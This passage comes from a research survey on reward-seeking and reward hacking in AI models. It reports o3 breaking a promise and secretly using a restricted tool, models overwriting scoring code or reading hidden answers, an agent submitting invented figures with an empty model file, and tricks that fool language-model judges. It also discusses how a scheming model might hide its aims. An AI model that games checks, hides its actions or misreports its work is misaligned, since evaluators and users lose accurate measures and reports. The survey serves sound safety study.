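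The researchers also limited the documents to what each authority rewards. They left out how AI models respond because a model might simply copy the behaviour it read about. Besides loops and comprehensions, they used single or double quotation marks and two styles of error handling. The other authorities, besides the grader, were users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU regulation. The regulation was a control because they expected it to influence models the least.

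### Whether the gap measures the right thing

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version's gaps favoured the authority it had been trained to please. On the choice between loops and comprehensions, the grader-trained version had a gap of 81 points in favour of the grader over users.

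On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader instead. The researchers point out that gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader before training, and that this version had learned its preference least well. Their explanation is plausible, but it means that which side a single version favours is weak evidence about what it aims at. Comparing two versions of a model is more informative, because any bias in the documents affects both.

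They made such a comparison with two open models that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack. Redwood rewarded the models for passing unit tests, and both learned to edit the test files. On short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour on loops and comprehensions was 86 points for the reward-hacking version of gpt-oss-120b, against 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points, against 2 for the original. Redwood separately had the impression that gpt-oss-120b responded more strongly to this training, which fits its larger change.

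New beliefs about quotation marks or loops affected Redwood's models more than they affected the original models. The documents that taught these beliefs never mentioned editing test files, so there would have been little reason for this difference if Redwood's models had learned only to edit test files. Training on one kind of cheating seems to have made them more responsive to graders in general. This is the best evidence that the gap measures something broader than a single learned exploit, although it comes from two models and the effect in one of them was small.

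### The results for o3

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints (versions saved at different points in training) from the same capabilities-focused part of o3's training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of feature, pair of authorities and direction of preference, and tested them on 14 sets of programming tasks.

Averaged over all the tasks, the gap in the grader's favour rose between the earliest and latest checkpoints for all three rivals (estimated probability 1.000 to three decimal places in each case). Gaps between the other authorities changed much less, though the preference for users over EU law probably rose too (probability 0.98). Results were less consistent within individual sets of tasks. On ordinary programming exercises, the probability that the grader's gap rose was between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on the rival. On programming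 tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the gap between grader and users probably fell.

Quotation marks matter little to anyone, so Højmark and colleagues also tested a choice between honesty and finishing a task. Their test, Broken Promises, gives the agent a programming job that it can complete only with a restricted tool. To get access to the tool, it must promise a supervisor never to use it. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, they swap preferences. The agent then broke its promise at these rates:

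| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one run, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated any broken promise as a failure, and considered admitting that it couldn't do the task. It then reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, which would fail. It promised not to use the tool, then used it without telling the user.

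The late checkpoint had broken its promise at about the same rate before it learned from any documents. So believing that the grader rewards finishing left its behaviour roughly unchanged, while believing that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its promise more often. The documents that taught it the grader rewards honesty also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished, so the model wasn't being honest to please its developers. Log Falsification gave a similar result, with a small gap between the two beliefs early in training and a large one late. For these checkpoints, good behaviour on a test of honesty could depend heavily on whether the model thinks the grader rewards it.

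### Other explanations for the rise

The late checkpoint might simply be better at remembering the documents. Both checkpoints could answer direct questions about them, but the late one brought them up more often while working. When Højmark and colleagues counted only runs in which the model correctly recalled a preference, the gap still rose, with a probability of at least 0.997 against each rival. However, this left very little data from the early checkpoint. On each of the ten tasks they had added to their original four, at most 1.1% of its runs qualified, and on several none did. The rise also remained when they compared runs with similar amounts of reasoning.

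A harder problem is that, while they worked, the models thought about the grader but almost never mentioned the preferences of users, leadership or EU law. In those runs, the model may not have chosen between two authorities, because the grader's preference may have been the only one that came to mind. The researchers regard this as part of what they are measuring, since a model that aims to please an authority will tend to think about that authority. That is reasonable, but remembering only the grader's wishes is different from remembering everyone's and choosing the grader's. The run in which o3 recalled the leadership's demand for honesty and broke its promise anyway is a clear case of the second kind, but the researchers selected it as an example, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

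A model might also associate programming more with graders than with users, especially once it has become a better programmer. Højmark and colleagues suggest setting the grader against Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely related to code, but they haven't run that experiment. They also studied just one training run, mostly with short tasks, and had to adjust their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. If the method finds no gap in a new model, the model may not seek reward, or the recipe may need more work.

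### Why the researchers didn't put the preferences in the prompt

A much easier method is to state in the prompt that the grader prefers one style and users another. When Højmark and colleagues tried this, both the early and late checkpoints of o3 shifted towards the grader's preference, but the shift didn't consistently grow with training. When the preferences were in the user's message, the grader's lead over users rose from 56 points in the early checkpoint to 69 in the late one, while its lead over leadership barely changed, from 50 to 48. When the preferences were in either of two other parts of the prompt, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps.

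The researchers think that metagaming spoiled the measurement. A prompt that sets a grader against a user looks like a test, and the model may respond to whatever it thinks the test is for. In one run, the late checkpoint noted that the grader preferred double quotes, suspected that the exercise was about loyalty to OpenAI, and used single quotes. With GPT-5.5, a later model, a one-line hint that the task had a hidden purpose turned gaps of 19 and 40 points in the grader's favour into gaps of 9 and 5 points against it.

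The two methods disagree about whether reward-seeking grew during o3's training, and the researchers trust the document method. Part of their reason is that they expected reinforcement learning to increase reward-seeking, and the document method showed that increase. The expectation is sensible, but it isn't evidence that one method is right. The prompt method had passed a similar check, correctly identifying whom a model was trying to please when the researchers had told it to please someone. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would shrink its gaps in the prompt experiment whatever its motives. The better argument for the documents is that they remove the obvious sign of a test. The researchers used automated graders to look for signs of suspicion in about 80,000 runs, then checked the strongest candidates by hand. They found only one run in which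 a model considered that what it had learned might be false. The search would have missed a model that didn't express its doubts, and future models may be better at noticing planted beliefs.

### Reward, completion or habit

An agent that changes its behaviour to suit the grader may want reward. Or it may have a drive to complete tasks, and treat the grader as the best guide to what counts as complete. It may also have no goal behind the behaviour, only a habit of following anything that looks like a scoring rule, learned because doing so worked in training. The gap that Højmark and colleagues measure doesn't show which of these explanations is right. They also say it doesn't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that uses reward to protect some other goal.

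The motives lead to different behaviour when reward, completion and familiar cues come apart. For the postage agent, some suitable tests would be:

| Change to the task | If it wants reward | If it wants to complete tasks | If it acts from habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests are impossible, and the grader gives full marks for admitting it | Admits it | Keeps trying to pass the tests | Does what usually worked in training |
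| The agent is convinced that nobody will score its work | Has no reason to continue | Finishes the function | Carries on as usual |
| A familiar "score" field remains, but the agent knows that it no longer affects the reward | Ignores the field | Ignores the field unless it helps with the task | Follows the field |

Broken Promises comes close to the first of these tests. A plain drive to finish the job would have led the late checkpoint to break its promise whatever the grader rewarded, but the checkpoint mostly kept its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A drive for completion can still explain this if the model thinks a task is complete when it satisfies the grader. That drive would be very hard to distinguish from a goal of getting reward, so the second test in the table would be more useful. None of these experiments on o3 includes that test, which would also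 be difficult to run because a model that suspects hidden graders everywhere may not believe that nobody is scoring it.

There is evidence both for and against habit as the explanation. The late version of o3 decoded an obscure programming language to find out what would score well, and it treated "score" differently from "loss". A habit would have to be quite flexible to produce that. Redwood's reward-hacking version of gpt-oss-120b behaved more mechanically. When researchers asked it in a plain chat what style users preferred, in 23 of 96 runs it gave no usable answer and instead tried to consult a code repository, the web or some other source it could not reach. Searching had presumably been rewarded in training, but it was useless here. Real models may well have a mixture of these motives, and the mixture could differ between programming and conversation.

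In judging how dangerous a model is, it matters most whether the model wants reward in the episode for its own sake or as a means to something later. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one of the researchers concludes that for this version of o3 "we can't tell what it is". Asking the model about its motives doesn't help much, because almost any question about reward makes it speculate at length about what the questioner wants to hear. A commenter argues that the experiment still helps to settle the question, because a schemer would be foolish to follow such an obvious hint. Doing so would reveal its misalignment to developers who have good techniques for removing the behaviour, so a model that follows the hint anyway is probably close to an episode-reward seeker.

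The researcher replies that o3's training had so far given it little reason to hide its interest in reward. A schemer might also judge correctly that developers won't do expensive retraining just because a model gave an odd number in a toy test. It might even have come to pursue reward out of habit, without thinking about its later goals each time.

The commenter is right that following the hint is some evidence against o3 being a careful schemer, but the evidence is weak. The argument depends on the model expecting to be penalized if caught, and there is little sign that o3 expected this. The researcher also doubts that o3 was covertly pursuing a long-term goal, because its ability to carry out long tasks was limited. This is reassuring about o3 at the time of the experiment, but less so for later models that can work for longer.

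## Passing the tests without doing the task

An agent that wants a high score, or habitually chases one, can get it without doing the task only if the grader gives high scores for something else. Most automatic graders can be made to do this. A scoring program can't directly check whether the agent did what the developer wanted, so it measures something that usually accompanies success. On a coding task, it runs the agent's program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with stored answers. On a machine-learning task, it compares predictions with known values. If speed matters, it also times the code. On a long assignment, it may check only that certain files exist and have the right format.

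An agent can get a high score without doing the task if it can see what the grading program checks, find the right answers, or change the program itself.

### Where the score and the task come apart

The postage agent hard-coded its prices after reading the test file. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a similar case on a larger job, in which an agent had to prepare data, train a model on it and report the model's performance. A program checked only that the report contained three performance figures and that a model file existed. The agent, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning it on examples, read this program and noticed that the program never opened the model file. It made up plausible figures and submitted them with an empty model file. The submission passed every check the agent could see.

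Agents sometimes pass a test by finding the answer instead of working it out. METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI models, asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scoring system had already computed the correct output to compare with o3's. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* reports that o3 wrote code that searched the running scoring program for this output and returned it. The code also disabled a step that the timer depended on, so it appeared to finish almost instantly. Agents can also find answers in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source software. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that agents have found information about later versions of the code in a project's own version history.

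Metadata can reveal the answer to a task even when it wasn't stored as an answer. In another of Thaman's tasks, the agent had to search a 50-megabyte log for records that met certain conditions. Searching the log took about eight tool calls. In one run, o3 got the correct answer without searching it. It listed the contents of the task folder, found an index that the grader used internally, and copied the matching records from the index in two calls.

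An agent may also be able to change the scoring code. METR gave o3 a task that involved solving competition programming problems. The model replaced the function that evaluated solutions with one that always reported success, then submitted a trivial program for every problem and recorded perfect accuracy. On another task, it redefined equality inside the scoring program so that any output it gave would match the right answer.

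An agent that can only read the grader's files, such as an index, may learn which output will score well, but it still has to produce that output. If it can also edit the grader, it can replace the evaluator and no longer needs to produce any particular output.

NIST divides these cases into "solution contamination", where the agent gets information that reveals the answer, and "grader gaming", where it exploits a flaw in the scoring. In NIST's own logs, solution contamination led to a successful result in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, and at least 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified. On Cybench, NIST identified three such runs by GPT-5 and one by o3, but none by the other models it tested. These rates are very low, but NIST wasn't trying to elicit this behavior.

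### METR's observations in 2025

In June 2025, METR published examples of reward hacking by o3, which it had tested on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research problems. An early version of o3 reward hacked in 0.7% of HCAST runs. It did so in roughly 30% of RE-Bench runs, more than 43 times as often, and in every run of one RE-Bench task. METR saw similar behaviour in the released version of o3, and in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1.

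The difference between the two sets may be due to the model being able to read the entire scoring function on RE-Bench. METR suggests this made the function easier to bypass and may have given the model the idea of doing so. This fits the argument that knowledge of the grader is useful within a single episode. But the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR used different software to connect the model to its tools, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the scoring code.

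METR probably missed some cases. On RE-Bench, it inspected runs with suspiciously high scores, then read every run on the tasks where it had found hacks. On HCAST, where scores can't exceed 1, it used another model as a monitor to flag suspicious runs, then checked those by hand. When METR tried both methods on the same runs of an older model, each missed hacks that the other caught (two for the score-based search and one for the monitor).

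On the programming-competition task, o3 often wrote code to read answers as if they were stored in its environment, although none were. METR counted these runs as reward hacking because it thought the behaviour probably came from training, but acknowledged that it's unclear whether trying to read nonexistent answers is cheating.

After o3 planned the trick with the graphics program, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably said that its hacks were what the user wanted. On one task, METR added an instruction not to cheat, but o3 still planned to cheat in most runs.

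METR paid people according to their scores on the same tasks, so they too could gain from cheating, but it knows of only one case in which a person used this kind of hack. Some people cheated in simpler ways, such as not starting their clock on time. METR concedes that people might have used the more technical methods more often if they had had no simpler ones.

METR points out that a model receives no reward for its score on an evaluation, because nobody uses that score to update its parameters. An episode-reward seeker that understood this would have had no reason to hack METR's tasks. The models that did so may have thought they were in training, cared about the score itself, or carried over a habit from similar-looking training environments. We can't determine from the evaluations which explanation is right, but under all three the behaviour probably comes from training that rewarded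 it or something close to it.

### When honest work gets harder

METR found its cases while measuring what models could do. Thaman built the Reward Hacking Benchmark specifically to measure how often models take a shortcut when an honest solution is available. Its four families of tasks are building a data pipeline, investigating logs, speeding up code and reconstructing damaged records. The prompt doesn't mention evaluation or oversight. A grader outside the sandbox recomputes the right answer, and separate rules search the log of the agent's actions for exploits, so a run can count as both correct and exploitative.

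Thaman tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on single tasks and on chains of up to seven linked tasks. Each task also had a harder version, with more data, tighter limits on time and memory, or additional hidden checks. The same shortcuts were available in both versions. These are the exploit rates for six of the models:

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder versions |
|---|---|---|
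| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All 13 models had a higher rate on the harder versions. The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be reliable on their own, but the overall pattern is very unlikely to be due to chance. Successful honest runs took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the harder ones, so the shortcuts saved more work there.

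The postage example shows why this might happen even if the agent learns nothing new about its grader. With an even chance of a second check, cheating was worth 0.45 and honest work 0.6. If the function were harder to write and honest work succeeded only 40% of the time, cheating would be worth more. A low exploit rate on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence about how a model will behave on hard ones.

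Exploit rates were low on chains of one or two tasks, rose moderately up to four, and jumped at five. Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth task, the first that the grader checks using data or limits the agent can't see. In the first four, the agent can mostly check its own work. Thaman suggests that an agent is more tempted by a shortcut when it can't confirm that its honest work is good enough. This is plausible, although a hidden check also makes cheating less likely to succeed. Longer chains also offer more opportunities to cheat, but that would explain a steady rise better than a jump. Moving the hidden check to an earlier task would test Thaman's explanation more directly.

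Training seems to affect exploit rates a great deal. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and their initial training on text, but DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's exploit rate was more than twenty times V3's, and it was higher in all four task families. Reinforcement learning may not account for the entire gap, because the two models differ in all of their later training. At each of the other three companies, the models that relied more on reinforcement learning for reasoning also had higher exploit rates, though Thaman notes that differences in ability or training data could contribute.

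In the models whose reasoning Thaman could read, 72% of exploitative runs included an explicit justification, and most of these described the shortcut as an ordinary way to save effort. In the run with the empty model file, for example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero reasoned that time was short and that it should prioritise a valid submission. So a model's reasoning can show that it used facts about the grader without showing that it thought this was wrong.

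### Shortcuts planted in the data

A grader can be secure and still reward the wrong thing. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) left the scoring program alone and put a shortcut in the data. They gave agents a training set, a public test set and a fixed time to get the best possible score on the public test. The researchers then scored the result again on a hidden test set where the shortcut didn't work.

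In one of the three tasks, each row of data belongs to an "entity", such as a user or device, and the same entities appear in the training data and the public test. Part of the value the agent must predict is specific to the entity and unrelated to the rest of the row, so the agent can get a very good score by looking up that entity's earlier values. The hidden test contains only new entities, so the agent has no earlier values to look up. Another task uses near-duplicates instead of entities, so each public test row has close copies in the training set with exactly the same value.

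The labels in the last task are coin flips, so no method can be expected to do better than 50% on new data, and the only honest solution is to report that there is nothing to find. An agent can still get a higher public score by trying many sets of predictions and keeping one that happens to fit. It can also read the file that contains the public labels, although its instructions allow it to use them only through the scoring program.

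The researchers ran seven agents on about 180 tasks each, and two language models judged whether the final submissions were reward hacks. The judges classed 57.1% of runs as hacks, with rates ranging from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi's low rate is misleading because it recorded no experiments in over half of its runs. In the others, its rate was 46.8%. Half of all runs included a rule against relying on such shortcuts, and the rate in those was still 54.0%.

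The rate depended heavily on the task. It was 82.5% with repeated entities and 72.5% with near-duplicates, but only 16.3% with random labels. Agents on the random-label task often read the labels and used them to compare methods, but the judges counted this as a hack only if it shaped the final submission. The overall rate also fell from 70.7% on the smallest datasets to 47.9% on the largest, perhaps because more data makes the legitimate pattern easier to learn. That would fit Thaman's results, although the rate on the repeated-entity task didn't fall as the data grew.

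The hidden test scores give some support to the judges' decisions. On the entity and near-duplicate tasks, every run they classed as a hack did worse on the hidden test, usually by a wide margin, while the typical difference for the other runs was tiny. But the judges had seen the hidden scores, so this is not independent confirmation. A third judge, from a company that made none of the agents, gave a similar overall rate of 59.5%.

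### What the agents wrote about the shortcut

Prasad and colleagues also examined whether agents recognised what they were doing. They took the 681 runs that both judges had classed as hacks and had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, read what each agent had written:

| What the agent wrote | Share of the 681 runs |
|---|---|
| Named the shortcut and presented it as a success | 42.7% |
| Questioned whether the method was valid | 16.6% |
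| Mentioned only overfitting or generalisation | 33.0% |
| Showed no awareness | 6.8% |
| Left no usable text | 0.9% |

The first three rows add up to 92.4% of runs with some awareness, but that total includes runs that only mention overfitting (fitting quirks of the available data that won't recur). Any competent analyst would mention it, even without noticing the planted shortcut. The better figure is 59.3%, the share of runs in which the agent named the shortcut or questioned its method. Only about one run in six contains anything like an admission that the result might not be valid.

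Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned its method in 34.7% of its hacks, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 1.1% and presented the shortcut as a success in 77.9%. The difference may reflect how each model writes reports as much as what it understood. An agent can also recognise a problem without writing it down, and the classifications were made by a single model that was also one of the agents tested.

### Beyond code and data

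Most of this evidence comes from programming, where a model might have learned specific tricks. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings, including office work and multiple-choice questions. They call reward hacking "specification gaming".

In two of the settings, an agent gets three attempts at a programming problem and sees the test results after each attempt. One of the tests expects a wrong answer, so the agent can pass them all only by fitting its code to the mistake. In another setting, the agent must complete several written tasks, but one of the task files is empty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the scoring script, saw that it checked only the format of the answers, and invented a summary of an article it had never seen.

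In the office settings, which don't involve code, a sales agent can meet its quota only by recording an invalid sale. A customer service agent is supposed to send every customer a link for rating its work, and the researchers measure whether it leaves out the link more often when the customer is angry. An email assistant has to decide which messages its user should read, including one from a colleague who recommends a different email assistant. The researchers compare how often it hides that message with how often it hides a similar one recommending a new assistant for the messaging service Slack, since it might hide both simply because they look like advertising.

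Every model gamed at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. On BAITBENCH, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate. The models and tasks differ, so neither result supports a general ranking of companies.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models, each pairing a model with a version given further reinforcement learning for reasoning. The later version gamed more often in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Most of these models had trained on mathematics and programming problems, so the effect was largest on familiar kinds of task but also appeared on others. Some of the increase comes from greater ability, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a setting to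 cheat.

All six models that the researchers tested at low and high reasoning settings gamed the tests more often at the high setting, although for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models gamed the tests at least as often without reasoning as with it. If gaming were an impulse that reflection corrects, more reasoning might be expected to reduce it, so the increase gives weak support to the idea that some of the gaming is deliberate, at least in OpenAI's models, where the increase was largest.

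### What cheating does to measurements

Cheating on long tasks is a particular problem for evaluators because they use those tasks to judge how capable the newest models are. In May 2026, METR published its Frontier Risk Report, based on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the finding that some of the runs that appeared to succeed on long tasks did so by hacking the evaluation or cheating in some other way. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites the risk report's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at early tasks from MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents recreate complex programs without seeing the original code.

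METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to have done so. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. This is roughly how agents whose goals end with the task would be expected to behave, but agents with longer-term goals might also behave this way while waiting for a better opportunity.

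METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, shows how much cheating can distort a result. METR summarises a model's ability as a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR runs the model on tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to its successes and failures. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. The model hid code in intermediate submissions to reveal what was in a hidden test suite, for example, and on another task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR had to decide how to score such runs, and its estimate depended almost entirely on that decision:

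| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | too long for the tasks to measure reliably |

The largest estimate is more than twenty times the smallest, and an extreme case shows why. A model might do every task of up to ten hours honestly and cheat on every longer one. If the cheating runs count as failures, its horizon is about ten hours. If they count as successes, the model never fails, so the tasks put no upper limit on its horizon. If METR discards them, it has no evidence about the longer tasks.

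None of these treatments is right in general. Counting cheating as failure is METR's standard practice, and it makes sense if the question is whether a user would get the work done. But it underestimates a model that cheated on tasks it could have done honestly. Leaving out the runs where the model cheated assumes that the remaining ones are representative, which is doubtful if models cheat most when the work is hard. METR didn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measure of the model's ability. It judged from other benchmark results from OpenAI and the general trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

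A similar problem affects benchmarks that the public uses to compare models. According to Rogero, Cursor, which makes a code editor, checked 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. A model acting as auditor judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved a known solution rather than working one out. NIST found a rate of only 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified, but that figure was a lower bound, and the two checks used different models, benchmarks and counting methods.

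The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found cheating in its cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters, within rules about which systems it may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked for cheating tried to cheat at least some of the time. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, there were five such models, and GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its runs. Some models searched the internet for solutions, while others probed the evaluation software or attacked systems that were off limits.

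AISI saw no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more often, and other evidence is mixed. Rogero lists two analyses in which more capable models generally cheated more, though each had one company's models as an exception. A third analysis found the opposite. How a developer trains a model probably matters more than the model's general ability. But more capable models may find hacks that are harder to detect, so the measured rate of cheating could stay level while the actual rate rises.

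### Whether the agents misunderstood the task

Some of what these studies count as cheating could be a fair reading of unclear instructions. When o3 copied records from the grader's index, its instructions did not forbid using that folder. A data engineer who found an index next to a huge log file would probably use it. The same problem affects about half the runs in BAITBENCH, where the instructions asked only for the lowest possible error and never mentioned new entities. A shop that wants to forecast what its existing customers will spend, for example, should use their past purchases. Prasad and colleagues' judges could also class a submission as a hack even if it resulted from ordinary optimisation, so a run could count against an agent that was unaware of any problem.

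For NIST, what the model understood doesn't matter when the purpose is to measure ability, because a score no longer measures what it was meant to if the model reaches the answer by a route the evaluator didn't intend. That is correct, and it is why METR had to decide how to treat GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs even if the model thought some of its methods were allowed. But it doesn't tell us whether a model knowingly puts the score ahead of the task, and a developer would respond differently to such a model than to one that needs clearer instructions.

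The objection is weakest for the most blatant cases. No reasonable reading of a request to train a model allows an empty file and invented results. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues accept that they may have missed ambiguities in their settings, but point out that in most settings at least one model rarely gamed the task. This suggests that a model could work out what was wanted, although a model might also avoid a shortcut because it didn't notice one. METR's human participants are better evidence, because they worked on the same tasks, had money to gain and almost never used these methods.

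The models' own statements are harder to interpret. When asked, o3 said ten times out of ten that its plan for the graphics program went against the user's intention, but the question may have suggested the answer. In AISI's tests, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often said the action had been allowed. AISI accepts that some of this may be misunderstanding. The tasks require hacking, so a model has to work out which hacking the rules permit. However, AISI also found cases in which a model considered in its chain of thought whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

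The best evidence comes from the half of BAITBENCH in which the instructions were clear. An additional rule stated that a better score obtained through duplication or entity overlap, the shortcuts planted in two of the three tasks, didn't count as a success. The rule also required agents to report any such result and not submit it. The public score still rewarded the shortcuts, so agents had to choose between doing the stated task and getting a higher score. The hacking rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%.

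Prasad and colleagues also compared what agents wrote in matched pairs of runs, one with the rule and one without, where the agent had hacked in both. Among the 238 pairs with enough text to classify, agents given the rule questioned their own method more often (26.5%, up from 9.7%) and presented the shortcut as a success less often (36.6%, down from 55.5%). Agents given the rule therefore either named the shortcut or questioned their method in 63% of cases (26.5% plus 36.6%), so unclear instructions are a poor explanation for most of these hacks. In the other 37%, the agent may not have noticed that its method relied on something the rule had forbidden.

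## Writing for the judge: reward models, language-model judges and human raters

Unit tests can check a postage function, but not a letter that explains postage to customers, so a person, a reward model or a language model has to judge the letter. The postage agent can't hard-code its answer, because there is no single right answer. It can still raise its score by writing what the judge tends to favour, even if this doesn't help customers understand the letter.

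An agent may write what its judge favours out of habit, because training reinforced it. This requires no knowledge of the judge. Or the agent may reason about the judge during the episode and write to suit it, which requires situational awareness. Both processes could produce exactly the same text.

### How reward models and judges produce a score

To train a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask people which answer in each pair is better. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the standard approach, which uses the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a single number r and predicts people's choices from the difference:

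P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the reward model scores answer A 1 point higher than answer B, it predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit people's actual choices. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

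Suppose raters choose the more confident letter in 60% of pairs that are otherwise equally good. The reward model can fit this by giving confidence a bonus of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. The raters' preference was slight, but the language model can now get this bonus on every letter it writes by sounding confident.

A language model can act as judge without this training. Developers give it the prompt and the answer, often with a list of criteria or a correct answer for comparison, and ask for a verdict. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used judges that score an answer from 0 to 9. The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. A judge split evenly between 7 and 8 gives a reward of 7.5, and a change of wording that shifts the split slightly also shifts the reward.

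*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that some language-model judges marked answers as correct when they consisted of little more than "Thought process:" or "Solution", even though the judges had a correct answer to compare them with. False-positive rates were as high as 80%.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. The biases include higher scores for length, flattery and claims in an answer about its own quality. Noise tends to average out over thousands of scored answers, but bias shifts scores in the same direction each time, so training can reinforce the features it favors.

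### Biases that training finds without help

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage the "Nerdy" personality, a style users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to give answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher scores than answers to the same problems that did not. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", nearly 80 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

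The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt. During training, mentions of goblins and gremlins increased in those answers by nearly the same proportion as in answers with the prompt, although the reward applied only to the latter. OpenAI explains that developers can amplify such a habit by reusing a model's answers as examples for further training, and it found many creatures in the examples for GPT-5.5. A model that understood the reward would have had no reason to mention goblins where the reward didn't apply. We would expect a habit to spread this way, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the models knew what the reward favoured.

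A model in training doesn't discover every bias in its judge. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small language model on maths problems, with a language-model judge as its only source of reward. They tracked 14 kinds of worthless answer, such as a lone bracket or "Thought process:". Training can reinforce one of these only if the model produces it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues call the product of these two rates *exposure*. With 256 answers per training step, an answer that the model gives 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step.

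The unmodified model almost never gave such answers (19 times in 174,760 samples), and it did not learn to exploit the judge in 300 steps of training. The researchers therefore planted the answers by fine-tuning the model on small numbers of them. The model then learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first answer it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but was the one the judge accepted most readily in only 6. In six further runs, the researchers planted two kinds of answer, one that the model gave more often and one that the judge accepted more often. The model exploited the answer with the higher exposure in all six.

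A judge's worst flaw may go unexploited because the model never happens to find it. That protection would be much weaker against a model that can reason about the judge, since it could think of the flaw and try to exploit it.

Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems with planted answers, but in none of 12 runs on easy ones. The difference comes from the training algorithm, which samples eight answers to a problem, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the eight rewards. If a worthless answer is the only one of the eight that the judge accepts, its adjusted reward is about 2.5. If the judge accepts six of the eight, the same answer gets about 0.5. The judge accepts fewer answers on hard problems, so training reinforces a successful trick much more strongly there.

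Thaman found that agents took more shortcuts on harder versions of the same tasks. The agents may have been comparing their chances with and without them, or they may have learned to associate shortcuts with difficult work because training reinforced them most there.

### Convincing answers that nobody planned

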